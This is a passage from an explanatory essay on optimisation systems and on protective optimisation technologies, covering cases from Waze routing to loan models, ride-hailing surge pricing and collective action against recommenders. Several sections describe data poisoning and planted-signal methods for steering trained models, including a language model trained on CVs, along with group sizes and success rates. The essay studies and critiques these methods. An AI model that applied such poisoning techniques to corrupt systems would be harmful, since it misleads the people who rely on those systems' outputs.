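If the harms come from error, the provider needs better information and a way to hear from people who don't use its service. France is building a system like this for roads. Under a decree of August 2022, local authorities can mark stretches of secondary road as unsuitable for relief traffic in a national database that every navigation company can consult. A small town doesn't have to negotiate with each company separately.

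If incentives cause the harm, more information won't help much, and somebody has to change what the provider or its users gain. A toll would do this in the example. With 25 cars on the town road, one more car takes 5 minutes from the other drivers and 10 from the residents. If drivers considered the toll as bad as a 15-minute delay, using the town road would be as bad for them as a 20-minute trip (5 + 15), the same as the highway, and no further driver would gain by leaving the highway. The toll would work regardless of what the app's provider intended or how many rivals it had. It would also favour drivers who can easily afford it.

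A legislature can instead restrict the provider. France's transport code forbids navigation services from encouraging mass use of secondary roads to relieve main ones, according to an answer published by the Assemblée nationale. Overdorf and colleagues also want regulation, taxation and democratic governance to make providers take such harms into account. Until that happens, a town like Leonia could defend itself, for instance by slowing traffic on its streets.

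If regulators treat a harm that results from a provider's incentives as an error, they will give the provider better tools that it has no reason to use. If they treat every error as intentional, they may discourage providers from looking for harm, because a company that expects its internal research to appear in court has a reason to do less of it.

Negligence law partly avoids the choice between a mistaken objective and what the firm wants. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent did not have to decide that the companies wanted to harm K.G.M., only that they had not taken reasonable care. A similar duty towards people outside the service would require a provider to look for harm to them and act on what it found. Leonia would still have had to show that Waze had sent the cars, and the state's traffic counts suggest this would have been difficult.

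## Does optimising the world take the place of understanding it?

Optimisation can replace understanding as long as conditions stay roughly the same and the metric stays close to what people care about. Once either stops being true, a provider that knows only what used to work has little basis for deciding what to do.

The critics are worried about more than ignorance. At its strongest, their case is that a provider which can measure people and adjust their surroundings no longer has to explain their behaviour, ask what it owes them or argue with anybody about aims. In Phenomenal World's *Optimizing the Crisis* (2019), an interview with Gürses and Overdorf, Gürses said that optimisation "takes political contention and turns it into a mathematical issue". This case combines five claims, some of which could be true while others are false:

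- Steering by results requires no account of why anything works.
- Writing a problem as an objective settles moral questions without anybody noticing.
- A single total hides how people share the benefits, what rights they have and how they treat each other.
- People come to adopt the metric as their own goal.
- Social systems change when somebody optimises them, so the best setting does not stay the best.

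### From timber to people

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) traces the rise of linear programming, one of the main methods of optimisation, to the Second World War. Mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to find the best way to plan large operations on a limited budget, from wood production to the allocation of air forces. They used "programming" to mean planning logistics, not writing software.

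*The Smartness Mandate* (2022), a history by Orit Halpern and Robert Mitchell, connects optimisation with later projects such as "smart" cities. Gürses drew on an earlier essay of the same name for the point that optimisation systems deal with whole populations even when providers advertise them as personal. The media scholars Fenwick McKelvey and Joshua Neves, who introduced the 2021 collection *Optimization and Its Discontents*, treat optimisation as a way of thinking as well as a technique.

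A method's origins in war planning are not evidence that it is harmful now. The history is more useful for showing how the use of these methods has changed. They were once used to plan production with materials such as timber, which do not react to the plan. Digital services now use them to set feeds and fares, and people change their behaviour in response.

### Control without an explanation

Overdorf and colleagues credit the sociologist Martha Poon, who had studied credit scoring, with the original framing of the optimisation problem. *From New Deal Institutions to Capital Markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how American mortgage lenders moved from screening out risky applicants to accepting them at a higher price.

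A lender can set an interest rate that covers its losses without knowing why borrowers default. Suppose 10 percent of borrowers with a certain score default, and the lender loses half of the loan each time. It breaks even if the other 90 percent pay about 5.6 percentage points of extra interest (10% × 50% ÷ 90%). The calculation is the same whether the defaults are due to illness, divorce or dishonest brokers.

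If the default rate then doubles to 20 percent, the lender needs to charge 12.5 points, but it has already made the loans at 5.6. Before 2008 many American borrowers could keep up with their payments only by refinancing, which worked while house prices rose. A lender that knew this would have had some warning that defaults could rise. Gürses points out that pricing of this kind brought poorer people into a system that then dispossessed many of them.

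The best-known defence of doing without explanations is *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), which argued that with enough data "correlation is enough" and scientists could stop looking for models. One of its examples was Google, which ranked pages by incoming links without knowing why one page was better than another. Another was the biologist Craig Venter, who had found thousands of new species as unfamiliar genetic sequences, without knowing what the organisms looked like or how they lived. Anderson, then the editor of Wired, also quoted Google's research director, Peter Norvig, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. Norvig later denied having said this and disagreed with it.

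The physicist Sean Carroll gave the standard scientific reply in *What Good is a Theory?* (Preposterous Universe, 2008), which says that the laws that came after Kepler's rules for the planets applied far more widely and let people understand what was going on. Kepler's rules describe orbits, while Newton's theory of gravity also covers tides and cannonballs, which no table of planetary positions would have revealed.

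Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, proposed testing Anderson's thesis that science can do without theories by seeing whether learning algorithms could find the laws of nature in experimental data without human knowledge. The test is odd because a program that passed would have produced a theory. Its success would show that machines can do theoretical science, which doesn't support Anderson's thesis.

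Google Flu Trends is better evidence. It estimated the spread of flu from what people searched for. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, explains that the service's developers searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. They had to weed out searches about high school basketball, which is in season at the same time of year as flu. By February 2013 the service was predicting more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official figures showed. Helbing attributes the poor predictions partly to advertisements, which influenced what people searched for, and partly to changes in Google's search algorithms.

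Anderson was right that software can translate well without hand-written grammar rules. But "correlation is enough" poorly describes how providers make decisions, because they run thousands of controlled experiments a year to test what their changes cause.

### A button that works

Suppose a train-ticket service changes its "Buy" button from grey to orange. In a test with 100,000 visitors in each arm, the share who buy a ticket rises from 5.0 to 5.5 percent, a difference of about five standard errors. The service assigned the colours at random, so it can be confident that the change in colour caused the rise. This is better causal knowledge than most social science can offer. But the service has learned only the average effect across visitors, and it still doesn't know why the colour made a difference.

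Suppose half the visitors use phones, often outdoors, where the grey button is hard to see. The orange one raises their purchase rate by 1.4 percentage points. The other half use laptops, where the orange button looks like an advertisement, and their rate falls by 0.4 points. If *s* is the share of visitors on phones, the average effect in percentage points is

$$\text{effect} = 1.4\,s - 0.4\,(1-s)$$

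With *s* at one half, this gives the 0.5 points the provider measured. The company then starts selling to corporate travel departments, whose staff book on laptops, and the share of visitors on phones drops to 10 percent. The average effect is now −0.22 points, so the button reduces sales overall, even though its effect on each kind of visitor has not changed.

A team that knew the reason would have kept the grey button on laptops and looked for other things that are hard to see in sunlight. The team could have found the reason by experiment, for example by testing a grey button with a thick black outline. If that also worked on phones, visibility would be the likely explanation.

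The best reply is that the provider can keep testing. If it keeps showing the old button to some visitors, a loss of 0.22 points will typically reach two standard errors after about 80,000 visitors in each arm. That takes eight days at 10,000 visitors a day per arm, but more than five months at 500. A contextual bandit that records the type of device would learn to show each group the better button, without revealing why it works better. For a large service, not knowing the reason may mean only a few days of slightly lower sales.

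This reply works for buttons because feedback is quick, mistakes do little harm and the provider measures the loss. It doesn't work for mortgages, where losses appear years later and all at once. It also doesn't help with something entirely new, such as a voice assistant that has no buttons.

Not knowing why a change works also makes it harder to recognise when a good result was luck. Laufer and colleagues give an example from finance, in which investors who used Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a portfolio did worse than those who divided their money equally. The method favours investments with the highest estimated returns, and those estimates tended to contain the largest errors. If ten investments all truly return 5 percent and the estimates are typically off by 2 points, the highest estimate will average about 8 percent. A provider that tests ten versions of a service and launches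 the one with the best result has the same problem. Having a plausible reason for why that version did better would give some protection against mistaking luck for a real improvement.

### Moral choices inside the formula

An optimisation problem has an objective, a set of possible decisions, and constraints that any solution must respect. Laufer and colleagues argue that each of these involves moral choices, including whether to treat a value as an objective or as a constraint. In their example, a private company maximises profit while guaranteeing some transport to poor neighbourhoods, and a public agency maximises access within a budget.

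Suppose a city has 100 buses. A bus on a busy route earns £300 a day, and a bus in a poor neighbourhood loses £100. A company whose contract requires ten buses in poor neighbourhoods will run exactly ten there and make £26,000 a day. An agency that only has to break even can run 75 there, because the other 25 earn £7,500, which covers the loss.

Both organisations care about access and money in some sense. Laufer and colleagues write that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints, so a value treated as a constraint tends to get only the required minimum. The city could close the gap by requiring 75 buses in the contract. Even then, if cheaper fuel saves £20 a day per bus, the agency can run 80 buses in poor neighbourhoods, while the company will still run only the required 75 and keep the savings.

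Values don't always belong in the objective, either. Car makers advertise safety as their highest aim, but a car optimised only for safety would never leave its parking space.

The choice of measurement can matter even more. Laufer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. Software of this kind was applied to about 200 million people a year. It used predicted costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients, and the software recommended extra help for fewer of them. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

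This case supports the critics, but it also supports the main reply to them, that a stated objective can be disputed. The researchers had unusual access to both the objective and the data. If doctors had made the same decisions by instinct, the bias might have been just as large, and nobody could have traced it to a stated objective.

Defenders often go further and say that every policy has an implicit objective, so optimisation only makes explicit what people do anyway. Gürses has heard computer scientists say that individuals, societies and even birds all optimise, and calls this "an extreme reduction of how life works". Gürses's objection is logically sound. Laufer and colleagues note that any decision solves some optimisation problem if one narrows the options and words the objective to suit. Even the worst option becomes optimal if "maximise" replaces "minimise". So the claim that a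 policy has an implicit objective is true but nearly empty. If a town builds a crossing outside a school, an analyst can calculate the value the council supposedly puts on a child's safety, but the council may just have been keeping a promise to parents.

The benefit therefore comes from publishing the objective rather than merely having one. X published its ranking formula without the weights, which are the part people would most want to dispute.

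### What a total leaves out

The economist Amartya Sen has criticised judging a society by its total well-being. *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (Sen, 1979) separates utilitarianism into three parts: judging actions by their results, judging results only by people's well-being, and adding up that well-being. A metric such as total watch time is also a sum across people, but it adds up something cruder than well-being.

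Sen's lecture *Equality of What?*, given the same year, describes two people, one of whom gets half as much out of any income as the other because of a disability. Maximising the total gives the disabled person less money, although they were already worse off. Any service that puts its effort where people respond most does something similar. Suppose an advice service has ten hours to divide between Ann and Ben. With *h* hours, Ann's well-being is 2√*h*, while Ben's is only √*h* because his problems are harder.

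| Rule | Hours for Ann | Hours for Ben | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 8 | 2 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Equal hours | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Equal well-being | 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

A provider that reported only the total would call the first row the best, and the figure of 7.1 would not show that Ben gets a quarter as much as Ann.

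However, this is an objection to adding up the well-being figures, not to optimising. If the service maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two figures, the best answer is the second row. If it maximises the lower of the two, the best answer is the third. Engineers know how to build either objective into a service if asked.

Rights are harder to include, although a constraint, such as a ban on using medical records to set prices, can protect some of them. Sen thought formal evaluation could take rights into account, and later proposed counting their fulfilment among the results worth promoting.

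How people treat each other is the hardest thing to include in a metric. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) describes a guest at a garden party who would love to sit in the most comfortable chair and gladly takes it when the host offers, but wouldn't race others to it. A record of who sat where would look the same whether the guest was offered the chair or raced for it. Similarly, a birthday message from a friend who remembered is worth more than one from a friend who tapped on a prompt, but a metric of messages sent counts them equally. The provider could record the prompts, but it still wouldn't know who would have remembered without them.

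A single score also makes any two outcomes comparable, even when people have no settled view of which is better. Engineers can avoid this by keeping objectives separate. In the earlier example of the short cut, an engineer can rule out sending more than 50 of the 100 cars through town, because more than that makes both drivers and residents worse off. Any number from zero to 50 is a trade-off between the two groups, and the engineer can leave that choice to the council.

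Surveys can supply some of what logs leave out, and both Facebook and the researchers who re-ranked tweets used them. But Sen warns that surveys can mislead too, because people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to expect little and then say they are content. For example, a driver who has given up hope of steady pay may give the app a good rating.

### When people adopt the score

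In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a long European holiday that a relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

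Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) gives the example of someone who joins a social media platform to connect with people and then becomes obsessed with its numbers. Nguyen has since written a book on the subject, *The Score*.

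The main empirical case is a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of how the magazine US News & World Report changed American legal education by ranking law schools. Applicants used to compare schools with different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving a local community. After the rankings appeared, most applicants wanted to get into the "best" school on the list. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most of them eventually gave up that mission.

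Nguyen counts only some of this as value capture. A dean who pursues a higher ranking to keep the school open may still value the old mission, and is only responding to incentives. So is a student who wants a famous school because employers do. In value capture, the ranking itself has become the goal. Espeland and Sauder inferred this from online discussions among applicants, which are reasonable evidence that it happens but can't establish how common it is. Using a number as a temporary guide doesn't count either. Someone who aims for a step count, then considers after a few months whether they feel any better, is still judging the target by their own values.

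Capture can also leave a person's stated values intact. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth but judge every article by its citations. Nguyen calls this "application capture", a term that describes well how Facebook treated its 2018 metric for meaningful interactions.

People often choose value capture. They buy a step counter because they want the push, and it does get them walking. Nguyen accepts this, and accepts that the benefits of capture can outweigh the harms, but objects that the values fit poorly, like off-the-rack clothes. Institutions need measures that work the same everywhere, which means removing local detail. English land, for instance, was once measured in hides, a hide being enough land to support a family. This was more useful to know than the acreage, but only locals could judge it, so large administrations preferred acres. Similarly, Nguyen was miserable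 trying to climb ever harder rocks on the standard difficulty scale, and happy after switching to elegant climbs, which no scale measures.

Nguyen thinks a shared numerical target is worth the loss of detail when millions of people have to act together, as with vaccination or carbon emissions, but sees little reason for everybody to have the same goal in fitness or music. Most social media metrics seem more like fitness goals than vaccination targets.

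Value capture also weakens the evidence a provider relies on. If users come to want likes for their own sake, they will do more of whatever earns likes, and this will look like evidence in the log that likes measure what users want. Hiding the like count would partly test whether this has happened. People who used the count as a guide to what their friends enjoy should mostly carry on posting, while captured users should lose interest or change what they post.

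### An optimum that moves

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) offers a framework for judging where optimisation stops working, particularly in complex social systems. A city, unlike a mathematical problem, may change while somebody is optimising it.

Laufer and colleagues describe an example, the predictive policing software PredPol, which used records of past crime to recommend where to send police. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one starts with 11 recorded offences and the other with ten. The police patrol whichever has more, and find one offence a day wherever they go. After 100 days, the records show 111 offences in the first district and ten in the second. Each day's decision is the best one according to the records, but the records become steadily less accurate. Unlike in performative prediction, this happens without any change in how the criminals behave.

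More data of the same kind won't correct this mistake. The learning system needs a small piece of theory about where its data come from, so somebody has to understand that patrols produce records. The police could then patrol both districts and compare the offences found per hour of patrol, which would show that the rates are equal.

A moving optimum is not always a problem, because a system can follow it by learning faster than its surroundings change. Navigation apps follow traffic jams this way. They are less able to follow slower changes that don't show up as delays, such as a family moving away from a noisy street.

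### Optimisation that depends on understanding

Delivery firms and hospitals have gained a great deal from optimisation. The American delivery company UPS has reported that its route-planning software saves about 100 million miles of driving a year. Kidney exchange is a clear case in medicine. A patient may have a willing donor whose kidney isn't compatible, and two such pairs can sometimes swap donors. Suppose there are four pairs, and A can swap with B, B with C, and C with D. If a hospital matches B with C first, two patients get kidneys, and A and D have no one left to swap with. A program that compares all the options would match A with B and C with D, so all four patients would get kidneys.

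These programs depend on medical understanding rather than replace it. Immunologists worked out why bodies reject some kidneys, and without that knowledge the programs would have no list of possible swaps to choose from. The conditions are also unusually favourable for optimisation. Patients can't change their blood type in response to the algorithm, the number of transplants is close to what everybody involved wants, and doctors and patients can turn down a match.

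Even so, maximising transplants could leave hard-to-match patients waiting for years. Exchange programmes therefore have to decide how much priority to give these patients, and Britain's applies several objectives in a fixed order instead of combining them into one score. Kidney exchange also isn't an optimisation system in the 2018 sense, because it doesn't continuously adjust its patients to improve a metric. The critics' claims apply much better to feeds, fares and credit, where people react to the system and the provider alone chooses the objective.

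## What can the people affected do from outside the system?

People can change the data a system receives, or the surroundings it works in, so that its optimisation gives them better results. For example, a town can slow traffic on its streets, drivers can log off together and fans can rearrange their playlists. Several of these methods work well in simulations, but there is much less evidence from real services, and the gains often leave somebody other than the provider worse off.

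The people affected can use tools that Overdorf and colleagues call protective optimisation technologies (POTs) to remove a harm, reduce it or move it somewhere less damaging. They can do this without the provider's cooperation.

### Acting before the provider does

A provider looks at its inputs and picks the settings that serve it best. People who use a POT act first. They look for the cheapest change to those inputs that will make the provider's best settings good for them too. In symbols, the problem has two levels:

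$$\min_{x'} \big\{\, C(x \to x'),\; -B(\theta^{*}) \,\big\} \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, U(x';\theta)$$

Here *x* is what the system would normally sense, *x′* is what it senses after the change, and *C* is the cost of the change. *U* is the provider's gain, θ* stands for the settings it then chooses, and *B* is the benefit to the people the POT is meant to protect. Making −*B* small means making *B* large. Low cost and high benefit usually conflict, so a designer might fix the benefit and look for the lowest-cost change that achieves it.

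The provider's objective stays the same throughout. In the earlier example of 100 drivers and a short cut, adding 15 minutes of delay to the town road would cut its traffic from 100 cars to 25, as the toll did. But the delay would waste time, whereas the toll only moved money. Both roads would take 20 minutes, so the 25 drivers would gain nothing from cutting through. The town could add 20 minutes instead and keep them all out without making anyone's journey longer.

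### Slowing the streets of Leonia

Overdorf and colleagues tested this idea on a model of Leonia with 251 junctions and 661 road segments. They assumed the town could slow chosen segments, for instance with speed bumps, traffic lights or lower speed limits. Their software searched for the shortest total length of road the town could slow to make every route through town take at least as long as the highway. If three streets all led to one bridge, for example, the software might select only the bridge.

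| Extra travel time allowed on chosen streets | Highway speed below which Waze sends drivers through town |
|---|---|
| None | about 31 mph |
| Up to 25% | 26 mph |
| Up to 75% | 19 mph |

Residents use the same streets, so more protection makes their own trips longer. This drawback was greater in Lieusaint, a larger French town, where slowing streets by up to 75 percent lowered the threshold from 16 mph to about 10 mph.

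This protection fails in the worst jams, because when the highway stops moving, driving through the town is quicker whatever its streets are like. Leonia's mayor had complained most about days with delays at the bridge. Towns were using speed bumps against through traffic long before navigation apps, but calculating which streets to slow is new.

### Repaying loans to retrain a bank

The other case study simulates a bank whose model wrongly refuses loans to some people with little money in their accounts. The bank regularly retrains the model on new loans, so volunteers take out and repay loans that an algorithm has picked, which teaches the model that similar borrowers are safe. This is a form of data poisoning, or adding chosen examples to training data to change what a model learns. Attackers usually use data poisoning to cause errors, but the volunteers aim to correct them.

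Overdorf and colleagues trained a model on 800 of 1,000 German loan records. Ten extra loans taken out before the model was retrained reduced the number of wrongful loan refusals in the target group by nine. The reduction was seven when other people also took out loans before the retraining. On average, the number of wrongful refusals outside the target group did not change.

But the model also approved more people who would not repay. These wrongful approvals rose sharply from the seventh added loan onward, when the additions began to change how the model treated the purpose of a loan. The bank loses money on such loans, and the borrowers may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

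The method also needs the bank's training data, or a good substitute, and volunteers with the right profiles who can afford to repay. In the interview with Phenomenal World, Overdorf called it "maybe an unrealistic attack". Gürses doubted whether it was desirable to help people get loans from a system that charges the poorest most. The case study is evidence that a few well-chosen examples can change a small model's output, but it is weaker evidence that borrowers should try the method.

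### Logging off at the airport

Uber drivers have changed the fares set by a real pricing system. Fares at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, jumped repeatedly in the evenings, and neither traffic nor the number of arriving passengers explained the jumps. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) connects them with reports that drivers were switching off their apps together. Uber's software detected a shortage and raised the fare, and the drivers logged back on to collect the higher fare.

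The researchers' simplest model has two drivers. Suppose there are 1.2 customers on average, the normal fare is $20 and the surge can add at most $10 to that.

| What the drivers do | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Both stay on | $12 each |
| Both log off, then return | $18 each |
| One logs off and the other stays on | $4.33 and $21.67 |

Both gain by logging off together, but each would gain more by staying on while the other logs off. If the surge could add $20, logging off together would earn them $24 each, slightly more than the $23.33 either would earn by staying on alone. Neither would then gain by breaking the agreement, though each would still have to trust the other to keep it.

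Uber responded by capping the surge. The jumps at the airport continued, but the cap limited them all to the same height. Schröder and colleagues also checked prices on 137 routes in 59 urban areas and found similar patterns in cities including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. Prices alone can't prove that drivers caused those patterns.

This tactic makes passengers pay higher fares. It may also work less well where Uber now sets a driver's pay separately from the fare, because a higher fare does not necessarily raise the driver's pay.

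### False reports and false clicks

Residents near busy highways have reported nonexistent traffic jams and road closures, hoping that Waze would send drivers elsewhere. Researchers have fooled the app more thoroughly by feeding it false data that showed many phones moving slowly along a highway, after which it directed drivers off the road. In the 2018 workshop paper, Overdorf and colleagues said it was unclear whether such tactics work in the long term. Data from other Waze users driving down the street at normal speed can easily contradict a false report.

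AdNauseam, a browser extension, clicks on the ads its user sees, which hides the user's real interests among false ones. Privacy researchers call this obfuscation. It could also make an advertising network's data less useful, but only if enough people take part. Suppose people normally click on one ad in 100 and the extension clicks on all of them. About 1 percent of all clicks would be false if one user in 10,000 installed it, and about half if one in 100 did. The network could still discard the clicks of anyone who clicks on every ad.

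### How small a group can move a model?

One person's data rarely affect a large system. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked how many people would have to act together to do so. In their main example, the members of a group put an agreed signal into their data, such as an unusual character in their CVs, and pair it with the label they want. The group succeeds if the trained model gives that label to any CV with the signal.

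If the firm trains the best possible classifier, the success rate is at least

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

where α is the group's share of the training data and ξ is how often the signal appears in ordinary data. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal favour a different label. The formula leaves out the classifier's own errors, whose effect Hardt and colleagues corrected in a 2024 revision.

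The group only has to outnumber the outsiders whose data happen to contain the signal. If the signal appears in one ordinary CV in 10,000 and Δ is 1, a group with 0.1 percent of the data will succeed at least 90 percent of the time. If the signal appears in one CV in 1,000, the group needs about 1 percent of the data for the same guarantee.

The researchers tested this on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelancing site. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten computing skills. The signal was a small dash after every twentieth word. When the group could also change the skill labels in its data, it succeeded with fewer than 125 CVs, under 0.5 percent of the training set.

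Workers often can't change the labels that a platform trains on. When the group changed only the text, it had to change about 10 percent of the CVs that already had the target label, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole set. Even then, it could add the label to the model's list of skills but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction.

The experiment shows that a small group can gain control, but this does not necessarily make the system fairer. If adding a dash leads the system to label any CV as a database administrator's, employers will learn less from the label, and qualified applicants will face more competition from unqualified ones.

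### Sixty playlists

Music fans may have an easier way to help an artist. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each add one song to a playlist. The researchers took a recommendation model released by the streaming service Deezer and trained it on a million Spotify playlists.

The results depended mostly on where the song was placed. Small groups did best by placing it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. The model learns which songs tend to follow others, and it has so few examples of what follows a rare song that one more can change its prediction. With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations could reach 25 times its share of the training data. That was about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often received. Small groups that put the song in a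 random or fixed position got almost nothing.

Fans would need to know which songs are rare. Using publicly visible stream counts instead of the full data, a group with 1 percent of the playlists still achieved over 85 percent of the possible gain. The promoted song displaced recommendations for artists at all levels of popularity, and listeners still got mostly relevant songs.

No fans carried out the plan on a live service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use it too. These artists' fans are already organised. *Sync or Sink* (2025), a study of groups whose members follow a plan imperfectly, cites a 2021 news report that Taylor Swift's fans were sharing tips on how to make the old version of one of her albums disappear.

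### Work since 2025

Newer research suggests that small groups have less power in some settings. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. During training, the firm caps each person's influence and adds random noise. If ten people each push the model by 5 units and the cap is 1, their combined push falls from 50 to 10. Across four datasets, stronger privacy meant a group needed more members to succeed.

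It also made the firm's own model less accurate, which would be a drawback for any provider that used privacy as a defence. Solanki and colleagues found no evidence that any provider does this. Members might want some of this protection, because it makes them harder to identify.

Real campaigns also have to deal with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fans who want a recommender to promote a small artist while another group wants to make the same recommender worse in protest. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on success that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. Such estimates matter because people may take risks when they alter their data and need to know beforehand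 whether doing so is likely to work, as *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) points out.

Most of these methods only work after the provider retrains its model. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) describes a method for image recognition that works without retraining. In its example, a photo-sharing site often mislabels some users' pictures, so fewer people find them. Members of a group send the site public images, pool its answers and use them to train their own copy of the site's model. With this copy, they find a faint pattern for each type of picture that pushes the model towards the right label, then add the pattern to their own pictures before uploading them.

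In tests on standard image collections, fairly small groups closed most of the gap in accuracy. Users working alone needed up to 308 times as many queries in total, and pooling could take fewer queries with as few as five to ten members. The pattern might also push other kinds of picture towards the same label, so people could use it to mislabel pictures on purpose.

### Declining cheap orders

In 2019 two drivers for DoorDash, the largest American food delivery service, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver declined an order, the app offered it to another driver for perhaps 25 cents more, and they urged drivers to turn down anything below $7.

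An order that starts at $3 would need 16 refusals to reach $7. Suppose the app picks drivers at random and drivers outside the campaign accept the first offer they get. If half the drivers take part, the average order pays about $3.25. If 90 percent take part, the average is about $4.83, and fewer than one order in five reaches $7, because drivers outside the campaign accept the rest for less.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) modelled this problem. Average pay always rose, but taking part was worthwhile only when there were few surplus drivers. With a larger surplus, participants' earnings fell faster than other drivers'. The researchers suggest that drivers work in shifts, which would reduce the surplus at any one time. They had no detailed pay data from DoorDash, so the real effect is unknown. The researcher Lindsey Cameron said in Marketplace's *What if gig workers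 could train the algorithms that determine their pay* that the campaign could work, particularly in very small areas.

Hardt and colleagues describe why it is generally hard to start a campaign. If joining costs $2 and outsiders get half the benefit that members do, joining pays only once a member's benefit exceeds $4, so the first people to join probably lose money. Somebody may have to support them until the group is large enough to sustain itself.

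### Deception, displaced harm and retaliation

The workshop paper addresses three objections to obfuscation that Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum discussed in a book on the subject: that it is dishonest, wastes resources and pollutes databases. It answers the charge of dishonesty by arguing that optimisation systems are not about knowledge, so a false input is better understood as "unsolicited feedback".

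That reply is weak, because most large services also inform people. A driver who sees a false road closure on Waze takes it as fact, and may be on the way to a hospital. Some Pokémon Go players added fake parks and footpaths to OpenStreetMap, a free public map, to make more creatures appear nearby. This misled people who had never played the game. But speed bumps, repaid loans and declined orders deceive nobody, so the objection applies to particular tools, not to POTs in general.

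When people called POTs unethical, Gürses asked why they had never questioned companies that make money from publicly funded infrastructure. This is a fair point about Waze, but it doesn't address the effect on neighbouring towns. Cars that stay out of Leonia may drive through those towns instead, and they could then slow traffic on their own streets. The towns with the least money for roadworks might end up with the most traffic.

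Overdorf and colleagues accept that in such an arms race, those with the most knowledge and resources are likely to have the most effective tools. The provider is often one of them, and it can also wait for better models. Bhange and colleagues cite earlier work on people who alter their photos to mislead face recognition. Once a company has copied an altered photo, the person can't change that copy again, and a later model may recognise the person despite the changes.

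Providers can also remove tools, as Google did when it took AdNauseam off its Chrome Web Store in January 2017, or expel people. A driver expelled from Uber loses an income, which is a much bigger loss than one driver is to Uber. The workshop paper therefore recommends tools that providers can't detect. This conflicts with the hope, also expressed in the paper, that POTs will work as protest, since a protest has to be visible.

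Even a successful POT leaves the work to the people who were harmed. Leonia's residents would get slower streets and the volunteers would take on debt, while the provider would bear neither burden. Gürses agrees that POTs are not sufficient but considers them necessary. They are easiest to defend as temporary relief when few bystanders would be harmed and the alternatives are slow. Leonia, for example, spent four years in legal disputes over its traffic rules and lost.

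### Pooling data and bargaining

Workers can also pool information without changing what a platform measures. Turkopticon, one of the 30 cases of collective action that Sigg and colleagues collected, lets people who do small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the clients who post them. The Driver's Seat Cooperative, which drivers own, collects data on their work and earnings. Worker Info Exchange helps gig workers request their records from platforms. The Oxford study that found falling pay in Britain relied on records that drivers had requested from Uber.

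Pooling deceives nobody and produces evidence that workers can use in court or in negotiations. It doesn't raise pay by itself, though it can help a driver avoid bad jobs. Bargaining can achieve more, because a negotiated minimum of $7 would cover every order and every driver, whereas drivers in #DeclineNow have to push up the pay on each order separately.

Bargaining is difficult when platforms treat workers as independent contractors, and drivers who keep working during a strike may earn more. But Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise in 2024, and California passed a similar law in 2025. Workers and companies still disagree over access to data. Solanki and colleagues note that companies can cite privacy law to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives.

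Users who can't bargain may leave instead. *Common Ground* (2026), a workshop at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, lists the mass departure of academics from X to Bluesky as an example of a collective strategy. Leaving also takes coordination, and students who stay on Instagram because of their friends would need to coordinate too.

Gürses said in 2019 that the most successful POTs so far had come from traditional organising, such as Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders meeting face to face. When the researchers offered to build tools for Deliveroo organisers, they realised they would first have to ask the riders about their experiences.
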